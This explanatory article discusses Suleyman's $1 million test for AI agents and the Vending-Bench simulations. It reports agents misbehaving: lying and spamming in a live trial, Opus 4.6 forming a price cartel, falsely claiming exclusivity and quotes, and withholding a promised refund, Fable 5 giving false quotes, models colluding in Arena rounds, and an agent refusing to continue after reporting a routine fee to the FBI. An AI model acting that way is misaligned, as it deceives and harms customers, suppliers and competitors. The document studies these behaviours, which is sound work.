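# Can AI agents turn a small investment into a large profit online?

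## The $1 million test and what it asks of an agent

The $1 million test is a proposed test of artificial intelligence in which an AI system starts with $100,000 and has to make $1 million within a few months by selling goods online. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, proposed it in 2023 as the "Modern Turing Test". In the original Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a human judge holds a typed conversation and guesses whether the other party is a person or a machine. Suleyman kept the idea of one simple trial but asked the AI to run a business instead of holding a conversation.

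Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were about to pass Turing's test or arguably already had, and that people learned little from this about what the systems could achieve. He proposed testing whether an AI could carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. He thought a system that could do it might be as little as two years away. He set out the test in July 2023, after Bloomberg had reported the idea in June, ahead of his book.

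He had in mind the work of a small consumer-goods company: researching and designing products, dealing with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiating contracts, and creating and running marketing campaigns. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) quotes a more concrete account from Bloomberg, in which the AI looks for an e-commerce opportunity, generates blueprints for a product, finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, and sells the item on Amazon or Walmart.com with a listing it has written. Each step depends on the ones before it. A wrong measurement in the blueprint can result in several thousand unsellable items, and a late shipment can mean that the ads send buyers to a product that is out of stock.

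Suleyman expected the AI to do all the work, with a human still approving various points, opening the bank account and signing the documents. But a person who approves every product and rejects the bad ones is supplying much of the business judgement. Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on a site where users bet play money on future events, has a stricter rule. The AI may hire people or ask their opinion, but it must make the final decisions itself, and its owners may perform only those acts that the law requires of a human. Under that rule, an AI could pay a designer as long as the AI decided whether the design was good enough to sell. Anyone who runs such a trial therefore has to record every decision, repair or physical act by a person during the run, including any help with the identity checks that platforms require of sellers.

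Suleyman wrote that giving AI agents real tasks raised serious security and ethical problems, and that there should be a discussion, and likely a pause, before anyone deployed such a system.

### Artificial capable intelligence, and the wording of 2026

Suleyman wanted the test to mark the arrival of what he calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI). He complained that public debate had split between the AI already in people's phones and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a speculative, much more capable system. *The Coming Wave*, the 2023 book by Suleyman and Bhaskar that contains the proposal, defines AGI as the point at which an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. The book places ACI between the AI in phones and AGI, able to achieve a wide range of complex tasks but still far from fully general.

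This definition covers a wide range of tasks, but the test covers only one. Suleyman argues that a retail business combines so many kinds of work that an AI able to run one could do much else, and that most of the world's economic output passes in some way through screens that an AI could use. This inference is plausible for planning and negotiating, but an agent that learned to sell kitchen gadgets might be good at little else.

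The wording of the test varies. The book's version, reproduced in a reader's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, names Amazon where the essay has "a retail web platform", and introduces the instruction as "something like the following". Bhaskar and Suleyman's summary of *The Coming Wave* for the Next Big Idea Club is much looser. In it, an AI that can make a million dollars on the internet on its own is an ACI, with no mention of starting capital or a deadline.

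In January 2026 Suleyman restated the test in a post on X. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the question as "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?", and Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, gives nearly the same wording. The legality condition is new and rules out an agent that, for example, takes customers' money and never ships the goods, which the 2023 instruction did not explicitly forbid. The quoted question no longer mentions a retail platform or a time limit of a few months.

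Those two omissions greatly change the task. Without a specified platform, an agent could trade shares or cryptocurrency and never deal with a customer. Without a deadline, it could invest the $100,000 at a return of 7% a year and wait about 34 years for it to grow to $1 million. Suleyman probably did not intend either. According to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), an unofficial summary of his Financial Times interview, he described the test that February as taking $100,000, inventing a product, building a business, marketing it and ending with a million dollars. The 2023 instruction remains the most precise version and the easiest for a trial to follow.

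### What an AI agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, so it can write a business plan but cannot order stock. An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, to pursue a goal. The model reads its goal and the current situation, then writes a request to use one of its tools, such as a request to email a supplier. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and makes its next request, and this loop repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

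The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and in some designs it also runs helper agents that do part of the work. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the agent receives before it starts. Two trials of the same model can end very differently because, for instance, only one scaffold includes a bookkeeping tool. When Suleyman wrote that many of the ingredients were in place, two of his examples were early products of this kind: AutoGPT, which links a model's separate tasks together, and LangChain, a kit for building applications on language models.

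Memory is the difficult part because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and months of orders, invoices and complaints will exceed that limit. The scaffold then has to shorten the history or store it elsewhere, and the agent has to look up the right piece when it needs it. An agent that loses track of an order may place it twice. Researchers call the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps long-term coherence. In 2023, Suleyman listed reliable memory among the technical work still to do, along with planning that breaks a large goal into smaller ones and access to up-to-date databases of components or logistics.

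Two small experiments show how far the tools have come. In March 2023 the writer Jackson Fall told GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to act as an "entrepreneurial AI" with a budget of $100. ACS's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* reports that the model told Fall to buy a cheap web domain and set up a site with links to merchants of eco-friendly products. Fall carried out the model's advice. In 2026 the company Bottleneck Labs gave a later OpenAI model a Mac computer with full administrator rights, a bank account holding $250, a virtual card with another $100, an email address and a working iPhone app, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent, which the company named Saul, used its tools 1,129 times in 24 hours. In that time the model took in 320.7 million tokens, the word fragments in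 which models process text. It averaged about 284,000 tokens per tool use, presumably because the scaffold kept sending much of the history back to the model. Saul brought in no new revenue, and the company wrote in its own headline that the agent had lied and spammed, which helps show why the word "legally" matters in Suleyman's restatement.

Saul's day was a live deployment, a trial with real customers, goods or services, and money. In a simulated business, software generates the customers, suppliers and sales. A simulation costs little beyond the price of running the model, and researchers can repeat it many times under the same conditions to compare models fairly and see how much results vary between runs. But simulated customers do only what the programmers allowed for. A live deployment avoids that limit, but researchers can't repeat it with the same shoppers under the same conditions.

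### Three meanings of "make $1 million"

No version of the instruction defines "make". It could mean $1 million in sales (everything customers pay), a final account balance of $1 million (including the $100,000 the agent began with), or $1 million in net profit (revenue minus all costs).

Press reports in 2023 differed on whether the $1 million was a final balance or a profit. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes the AI turning $100,000 into $1 million, which is a final balance and a return multiple (final balance divided by starting money) of ten. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes a $1 million profit, which requires a balance of $1.1 million and a multiple of eleven. Manifold's question also specifies net income, and allows twelve months. The essay's phrase about making $1 million on a platform could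 even mean sales, since online sellers often describe their businesses by turnover. Suleyman's 2026 wording, "turn it into $1M", best fits a final balance.

Sales are by far the weakest measure, because an agent can reach $1 million in sales while losing money. Suppose it starts with $100,000, pays $25 for each item, including all costs, and sells it for $24. If it spends all the proceeds on new stock each round, its total sales pass $1 million in the fourteenth round, and it has about $56,000 left.

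The final balance can also misstate profit. An agent can raise it by paying suppliers late, and refunds or taxes may fall due after the count. Net profit accounts for these if the books are complete. They should include the cost of running the model, which a bank balance leaves out if somebody else pays for it. The choice of measure made a large difference in the Saul experiment, where Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447 in its headline, but the cash balance it reported fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. The two figures must count different things.

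### A worked example with invented figures

A simple example with invented figures shows how far apart the three readings are. An item sells for $30 and costs the agent $25, including goods, platform fees, shipping and advertising. The agent spends all its money on one batch, sells the whole batch, and spends all the proceeds on the next. Each cycle makes a profit of $5 on every $25 spent, or 20%.

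In the first cycle, the agent spends $100,000 on 4,000 items and sells them for $120,000. In the second, it spends that $120,000 on 4,800 items and sells them for $144,000. After *n* cycles the balance is $100,000 × 1.2ⁿ, and net profit is that amount minus the original $100,000. Cumulative sales rise much faster than the balance because they include the revenue from every cycle, which counts the same money again each time the agent reinvests it.

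| Target | Cycles needed | Cumulative sales by then | Balance by then | Net profit by then | Longest possible cycle if the limit is 3 months | Longest possible cycle if the limit is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in sales | 6 | $1.19 million | $299,000 | $199,000 | 15 days | 30 days |
| $1 million balance | 13 | $5.82 million | $1.07 million | $970,000 | 7 days | 14 days |
| $1 million net profit | 14 | $7.10 million | $1.28 million | $1.18 million | 6.5 days | 13 days |

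An agent that passed the test under the sales reading would have roughly tripled its money, well short of multiplying it by ten. The balance and profit readings differ by only one cycle.

The last two columns show the harder constraint. A cycle starts with the payment to the manufacturer and ends when the customers' money is available to spend again. In between, the factory makes the goods, a carrier moves them, shoppers buy them and the platform pays out. Two weeks is very short for all of that when the product is newly designed and comes from an overseas factory, and one week is hardly possible. If a cycle takes two months, three fit into six months. To multiply the money by ten, each of the three would have to return about 115%, so the item that costs $25 would have to sell for about $54. To make $1 million in net profit, it would have to sell for about $56.

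An agent can avoid part of this problem by selling things that a supplier makes or ships only after a customer orders. It then ties up little money in stock and can reinvest the rest faster. But it still has to pay for advertising before it makes sales, and the result then depends on how many people want the item.

That number would not simply grow along with the agent's funds. In the example, the agent sells 4,000 items in the first 13-day cycle and about 42,800 in the fourteenth, a rise from about 300 a day to about 3,300. The earliest buyers are probably people who were already looking for such a product. To reach others, the agent has to cut its price or buy more advertising per sale, and a thin margin leaves little room for either. If advertising costs rise by $2 an item, the return falls from 20% to about 11%, and reaching $1 million takes 22 cycles instead of 13. If they rise by $5,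 the money stops growing.

Competitors also shrink the margin. In *how to find trending product on Amazon*, a thread on Amazon's forum for European sellers, an anonymous seller warns newcomers that others will copy any profitable idea within a month or two. Another anonymous seller, in a thread called *Product Research*, offers an optimistic guess that a product with monthly sales of £1,000 to £2,000 might leave £300 in net profit. These two opinions are weak evidence, but the second implies a margin of 15% to 30% of sales, which suggests that the invented item's margin of just under 17% is not especially pessimistic.

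The agent could also spread its money over many products, so that no single product needs 40,000 buyers in two weeks. Each product then needs its own research, supplier, listing and advertising. The agent has to keep track of them all at once, so this approach depends more on long-term coherence.

### Luck, markets and ability

Critics objected from the start that the result would depend on much besides the machine's ability. A reader comment on Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots* claims that almost no humans can turn $100,000 into $1 million, and that those who can have existing wealth, criminal networks or luck. A Language Log reader argued that nearly all novelty gifts and fashion items fail, while the few that catch a trend earn enormous sums, so one would want to know how many failed products came before and after the hit. Hackaday's *The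 Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) observes that even people who have made $1 million often sell their company and fail with the next one, and asks how many times an AI would have to succeed. A few agents may pass by chance if enough of them try.

A competent agent may also lose money through bad luck, for example by picking a sensible product in the same month that three rivals launch it. Suleyman gave no estimate of how often a capable person with $100,000 would succeed, so there is no human baseline for judging whether an agent that ended with $200,000 had done badly or fairly well.

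Hackaday also objected that a spreadsheet script could pass the test by studying the past performance of mutual funds, given enough time. This objection holds for the January 2026 sentence but not for the 2023 wording, which rules out such a script by specifying a retail platform and a period of a few months. Language Log questioned more broadly whether success in a product-development game measures general capability at all. Many intelligent people would be bad at it or would decline to play, and another profession might just as reasonably define ACI as the ability to manage a lawsuit or a home renovation.

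The best reply came from Kenny Easwaran, a commenter on the same blog. He argued that the test is meant to detect a system that will make a big difference in the world by itself, rather than one with human-level intelligence, since anyone or anything that can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon amass wealth and power. That matches Suleyman's stated purpose and answers Language Log's doubt fairly well, because an AI that manages lawsuits would be impressive but would not finance its own expansion.

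The test also requires an agent to deal with the consequences of its earlier actions, which the usual benchmarks leave out. Exam-style benchmarks give the model a fixed set of questions with known answers, and nothing it writes changes the next question, so a perfect score on inventory questions doesn't show that it can keep a business in stock. In a business, a supplier may raise the price after reading the agent's email, a customer may want a refund for an item the agent described wrongly last week, and an error in the first order leaves less money for the second.

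However, Easwaran's argument depends on the word "reliably", and a single pass cannot establish reliability. The objection about luck therefore holds against the test as Suleyman framed it, with one attempt and one threshold. It is much weaker against trials that run the same agent many times, or that record each decision so that others can see whether the agent made money because its prices and orders were sensible or because the product happened to sell.

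## Vending-Bench: a simulated year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench is a simulated business in which an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a single vending machine. Each model runs the simulation several times from the same starting position, which reduces the role of luck. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, released the first version in February 2025 and a harder one that November.

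Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to measure long-term coherence. They reasoned that ordering, stocking and pricing are each simple for a language model, so an agent that fails at the whole job has probably lost track of what it was doing. They also wanted advance warning of AI's ability to acquire money, because in many scenarios AI needs money before it can become dangerous.

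### How a run works

The agent first uses a search engine to find products that sell well in vending machines and wholesalers near its address. It then emails the wholesalers to ask what they offer. To order, it must email the product names, the quantities, the delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. The goods arrive at a storage space a few days later.

A second language model plays the wholesalers. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-4o played this role and wrote each reply using real information about the company from the web. The agent gets a reply only if it writes to a real address.

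The machine has 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. Version 1 gave the main agent a helper agent for physical tasks, which stood in for a human worker or a robot. The helper moved goods from storage to the machine, collected the cash, set the prices and counted the remaining stock. The main agent could ask it afterwards what it had done.

Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, depending on the tool, and the agent can also skip to the next day. Every morning it receives a list of the previous day's sales and any new email. The simulator charges the agent $2 a day. Version 1 ended a run early if the agent could not pay for 10 days in a row, while version 2 ends it after more than 10 missed days. An agent that did nothing could pay the fee from its $500 for 250 days.

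### How the simulator decides what sells

No simulated person walks up to the machine. Once a day, the program calculates how many units of each product it will sell. Backlund and Petersson had GPT-4o assign three fixed numbers to every product: a reference price, a base level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond when the agent's price differs from the reference price. The calculation has this form:

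expected sales = base sales × price factor × weekday factor × month factor × weather factor × variety factor

The variety factor raises sales if the agent offers a good range of products and can cut them by up to half if it offers too many. The program then adds random noise, rounds the result, and limits it to the number of units in the machine.

As an invented example, suppose a can of soda has base sales of 6 a day, a reference price of $2.00, and an elasticity of −2, so that each 1% added to the price cuts sales by 2%. At $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, expected sales fall by 40% to 3.6 cans. If a sunny Saturday multiplies demand by 1.5, expected sales rise to 5.4 cans, but the machine can sell at most three if the agent left only three in the slot.

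Now suppose the can costs the agent $1.00. On an ordinary day its best price is $2.00, for a profit of $6.00. If the agent persuades the wholesaler to accept 60 cents, the best price drops to $1.80 and the profit rises to $8.64. At that cost, the agent cannot earn more from this product on such a day, because the formula doesn't include advertising, better product descriptions or customer loyalty. The agent can only buy more cheaply, price sensibly, choose a good range of products and keep the slots full.

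### Memory and the length of a run

In version 1, the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, or more than 20,000 words. To make up for this, the agent had three places to store notes: a scratchpad for free text, a key-value store that files each note under a label such as a supplier's name, and a vector database that finds notes similar in meaning to a query. None had a size limit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of every day's business in its scratchpad and never retrieved it.

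A version 1 run stopped after 2,000 messages, regardless of how many simulated days had passed. Most of these runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. A version 2 run lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports that a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to an online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, version 2 has a context window of 69,000 tokens, and the scaffold automatically trims the history when it exceeds that limit.

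Andon Labs also says that models output an average of 60 to 100 million tokens per run. That would be roughly 17,000 to 20,000 tokens per message, far too many for short emails and stock checks, so the figure probably includes the history that the model rereads at every step.

### The first version and its breakdowns

Version 1 scored each agent on net worth, which was its cash, plus any cash still in the machine, plus unsold goods at their wholesale price. Each model had five runs. These are some of the results:

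| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human worked for five hours through a chat window with the same tools as the models and no prior knowledge of the task. This person negotiated prices, bought a wide range of items to see what sold, and wrote down supplier addresses and account numbers, but missed the weekly pattern in sales that Sonnet noticed. The $844 therefore comes from a single attempt by a beginner.

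The human's run also covers only 67 simulated days, a gain of about $5 a day. The published averages suggest that o3-mini gained closer to $4 a day over about 107 days, and that it outscored the human because it had more time. Sonnet gained about $14 a day and was clearly ahead of the human in both total score and daily gain.

Even Sonnet's lead depends on whether runs are ranked by net worth, which includes unsold stock, or by cash alone. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. In Sonnet's best run by net worth, the agent ordered new goods whenever the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage, and the stock piled up.

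Most of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake of trying to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to stock the machine that morning. The goods arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The models often concluded that something had gone badly wrong, where a person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

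In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed and then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It reported this to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods had arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It then shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini kept writing that it would move on to the next day without using the tool that does so. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It gave up early, noticed hundreds of messages later that the delivery email had come after its attempt to restock, and began selling again.

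The gap between the expected delivery date and the actual arrival is partly a quirk of the simulator. A model that happened to check twice would have scored much better without being more coherent in general. But real deliveries also come late, so an agent that closes the business over a late delivery is not fit to run one.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns coincided with a full context window. Across nine models, the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped had a correlation of 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. They also ran GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse.

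This makes it unlikely that long inputs alone caused the failures. It is weaker evidence that forgetting played no part, since the correlation is based on only nine averages. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the window had filled, and in three of those seven they stopped within a week. Once the window is full, the agent loses its oldest messages as new ones come in, and the damage may take a while to show. The delivery mistake, however, can happen without forgetting. The agent had usually read the supplier's email only a few days earlier and misunderstood it.

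### What version 2 changed

For version 2, Andon Labs added difficulties it had encountered while running real vending machines. Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or advertising one deal and delivering another. Even honest suppliers start with high prices, so the agent has to negotiate. Deliveries can be late, and a long-standing supplier can go out of business, which leaves the machine empty unless the agent has another source. Customers can demand refunds at any time.

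Some changes help the agent, including better tools for notes and reminders and clearer instructions about its goal. According to the system prompt, the agent is named Charles Paxton, the machine is outdoors in San Francisco, nobody will help the agent, and only the bank balance after one year counts. Unsold goods are therefore worth nothing at the end, so an agent that hoarded stock, as Sonnet did in version 1, would score lower. The agent should sell down its stock in the last weeks and collect the cash from the machine before the year ends.

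Version 2 therefore scores the final balance instead of net worth. The rules and the length of a run also changed, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of version 1.

### The record scores

Five models have held the record in turn:

| Model | Date | Average final balance | Multiple of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 16 |
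| Claude Opus 4.7 | by May 2026 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | 31 |

The record nearly tripled in ten months, but not every step in the table is a clear advance. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 around their averages, so the two are practically level. Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is much larger than either model's margin. TechFeed reports a lower figure for Opus 5, about $7,000, from a round of the multi-agent version, where three models ran machines at the same location.

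Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages over six runs for three models that came after Astra. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5. Opus 4.8 had also done much worse than earlier Opus models (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Grok improved the most, since Grok 4.3 had finished its year with an average of $35.

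### What separates strong runs from weak ones

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

Buying matters so much because, under the demand formula, the agent has little control over how many people want a soda, but every cent it saves on the purchase price is profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too readily, according to Andon Labs' account in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and another time it bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. In one of its runs, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda. At ten cans a day, the $1.05 difference adds up to about $3,800 over the year, more than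 a third of Opus 5's profit.

Steady work matters because an empty slot earns nothing, and the agent cannot win back the lost sales. Astra's average profit was about $41 a day, so two weeks with an empty machine would have cost it nearly $600. In version 1, every model used its tools much less after about 120 days, and o3-mini's net worth levelled off and then fell as the daily fees continued. Financial pressure may have kept some agents working. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day.

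It is harder to say which of the two matters more. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Low tool use may also be a result of failure, since an agent that has declared that its business has failed has no reason to check the stock. Some high-scoring models lied to suppliers to get lower prices, but Andon Labs found that Astra, which has the highest score, never did.

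Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that models had gone from being slightly dreamy and confused to having a good grasp of their situation, Futurism reports. The change in Vending-Bench runs, from emailing the FBI in version 1 to restocking steadily for a year, fits that description.

### The $63,000 estimate and the cost of tokens

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year on version 2, which has no human baseline. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites this estimate to show how much the models could still improve. Astra reached about a quarter of the estimated amount, and Opus 5 about 18%.

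Nobody has ended the simulated year with $63,000, and Epoch AI gives the figure without a calculation. Reaching it would take an average profit of about $171 a day, or a little over $14 from each of the 12 slots. If an item earns $1.50, each slot has to sell between nine and ten of them every day of the year. Whether customers would buy that many depends on the simulator's base sales and elasticities. Andon Labs can look these up, but a player has to discover them by trial and error while looking for suppliers and overpaying for early orders. So $63,000 is better treated as a rough guide to how much scores could still improve than as what a capable person would earn. The only measured human result is still the $844 from version 1.

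Token charges come in two forms, the first of which is part of the simulation. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the system prompt lists a price of $100 per million output tokens among the agent's costs. Since the score is the agent's bank balance, the published figures are probably net of this charge. An agent that wrote two million tokens in the year would pay $200. The charge cannot apply to the full 60 to 100 million tokens, because few models on the leaderboard could have paid the resulting $6,000 to $10,000.

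The second is the real bill for running the model, which Andon Labs reports separately and does not deduct. It was $810 per run for Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting this bill and the starting $500 leaves a net profit of about $14,200 for Astra and $13,800 for GPT-6 Sol, which removes most of the difference between them. This calculation may count part of the cost twice if the game has already charged for output. It also subtracts a real expense from simulated money, such as Astra's $15,515.

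### Why a 22-fold return is not a pass

Opus 5 turned $500 into $11,182, more than 22 times its starting money. The $1 million test requires a tenfold return. Based on the return multiple alone, Gemini 3 Pro would have passed in November 2025 with a multiple of 11.

The multiple is so high because the starting money is so small. Opus 5's profit of $10,682 depended on the machine's 12 slots and on the demand formula. Once the agent can afford to keep the slots full, it has no use for more money. Backlund and Petersson's experiments also suggest this, although they used a weak model. When they gave GPT-4o mini $2,500 instead of $500, it sold only slightly more, and the results varied too much to be sure of even that. If Opus 5 had started with $2,500 and made the same profit, its multiple would have been about 5. With $100,000, it would have been 1.1. Even the $63,000 strategy would turn $100,000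 into only about $162,500.

The worked example in section 1 required a growing number of buyers, but the vending agent doesn't have to find any, because the formula supplies customers every day, starting on the first. The agent doesn't design a product, advertise, write a listing or build up reviews. Its suppliers are also language models, so a discount from them is weak evidence of what a real wholesaler would accept. It also has a full year, whereas Suleyman allowed a few months.

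In February 2026, when Opus 4.6 held the record, Futurism cautioned that it may be too early to tell whether the test shows that models can run entire businesses. That doubt still applies to the later records, because they were set on the same simulator, with one machine and guaranteed passers-by.

A better argument for taking the 22-fold return seriously is that a competent agent could repeat a business that works, so the small starting capital is no objection. Each machine needs only $500, so $100,000 could pay for 200. If each earned what Opus 5's did, together they would make over $2.1 million in a year, and about 170 would be enough to make $900,000 in six months.

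But the $500 buys only stock. The simulator provides the machine, a location for $2 a day and the passersby, all of which a real operator would have to pay for or find. Two hundred machines would also need 200 good locations, and an operator would use the best ones first, so the average machine would earn less than the first. And a single agent would have to track stock, prices and deliveries for 200 machines at once, while Vending-Bench has only tested whether it can manage one.

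## Agents trading against agents: Vending-Bench Arena and CoffeeBench

Vending-Bench Arena is a multi-agent version of Vending-Bench 2. Several models compete for the same customers at one location, each with its own vending machine and bank account. The agents can email one another, trade goods and transfer money, and Andon Labs scores each agent on its own final balance. When an agent plays alone, its profit depends on the demand formula and the simulated suppliers. In the Arena, its profit also depends on its rivals' prices, so it can gain by making agreements with them and by later breaking those agreements.

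An example with invented figures shows why. Two machines sell the same bottled water, which costs each agent $1 a bottle. If both charge $3, each sells 10 bottles a day and makes a $20 profit. If one agent cuts its price to $2.50, it sells 18 bottles and makes $27, while its rival sells three and makes $6. If both end up at $2, each sells 13 and makes $13. Both agents do better at $3 than at $2, but each has an incentive to undercut the other.

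An agreement between competitors to keep prices up is a price cartel, which is illegal in the United States and most other countries. An agent can legally escape a price war, for instance by stocking products its rivals don't sell.

### Opus 4.6: a cartel, false quotes and unpaid refunds

Claude Opus 4.6, which set the single-agent record of $8,018 in February 2026, organised a cartel in the Arena. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it recruited all three of its competitors, including the older Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent praised its own "pricing coordination". It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. It sold KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

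Opus 4.6 was also dishonest with suppliers and customers. It told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company, although it had bought from others and placed only one more order afterwards. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In another negotiation, it claimed to have quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 for chips, but no such quotes appear in the simulation's data. According to Inc., the agent offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars.

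The refunds were a small part of Opus 4.6's profit of about $7,500. A lie that wins a 40% discount can be worth much more. In the soda example in the previous section, a 40% cut in the purchase price raised the daily profit from $6.00 to $8.64. The discount from the lie applied to only one more order, however, and an honest agent can also get a lower price by comparing real quotes. No published figure separates what Opus 4.6 made by lying from what it made by buying and pricing well.

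### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5

In April 2026, Andon Labs compared Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 behaved much less ethically, but GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena without using deception. GPT-5.5 never held the single-agent record, so its advantage may be specific to the Arena.

Opus 4.8 came out a month later. Andon Labs found that it still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and did not find the deceptive or power-seeking conduct it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also earned less, with lower balances in both the single-agent game and the Arena.

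Two facts suggest that Opus 4.8 earned less for reasons other than its honesty. The model also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, Andon Labs' test of spatial reasoning, where lying brings no advantage. And Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports the company's own tests, describes a weakness against adversarial agents. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, in a post collected by Backlist, called this weakness one of the reasons for the lower score. A model will overpay if it believes the game's dishonest suppliers, whether or not it lies itself.

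The better conduct did not continue with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting lower. It also planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally.

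Selling to a competitor is legal in itself, and many real firms try to make their customers dependent on them. The false quote is more clearly misconduct because the agent lied.

### The July 2026 round and the wrong $11,182

On 24 July 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because they used human pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

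GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Several press accounts instead report $11,182 for Opus 5, which on Andon Labs' leaderboard is its average over five runs without competitors. Vending Times gives that amount as the highest average final balance, and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* also presents it as the result of the competition. The headline of the article that TechFeed summarises says Opus 5 colluded "to win", although it came second.

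The mistake makes collusion look more profitable than it was. Opus 5 made price agreements in the Arena and still ended with about 37% less money than it averaged in single-agent runs. The cartel may have reduced the effect of competition but did not remove it. GPT-5.6 Sol's $400 lead over Opus 5 is too small to show that undercutting the agreed price was the better strategy, since single-agent balances for the same model vary by more than that from run to run.

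Five days before the press reports, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed presents the Arena result as a direct challenge to that claim. The two may conflict less than TechFeed suggests, because agents can fix a price without deceiving each other, so a model that deceives less can still be willing to break competition law.

### CoffeeBench: six firms in one supply chain

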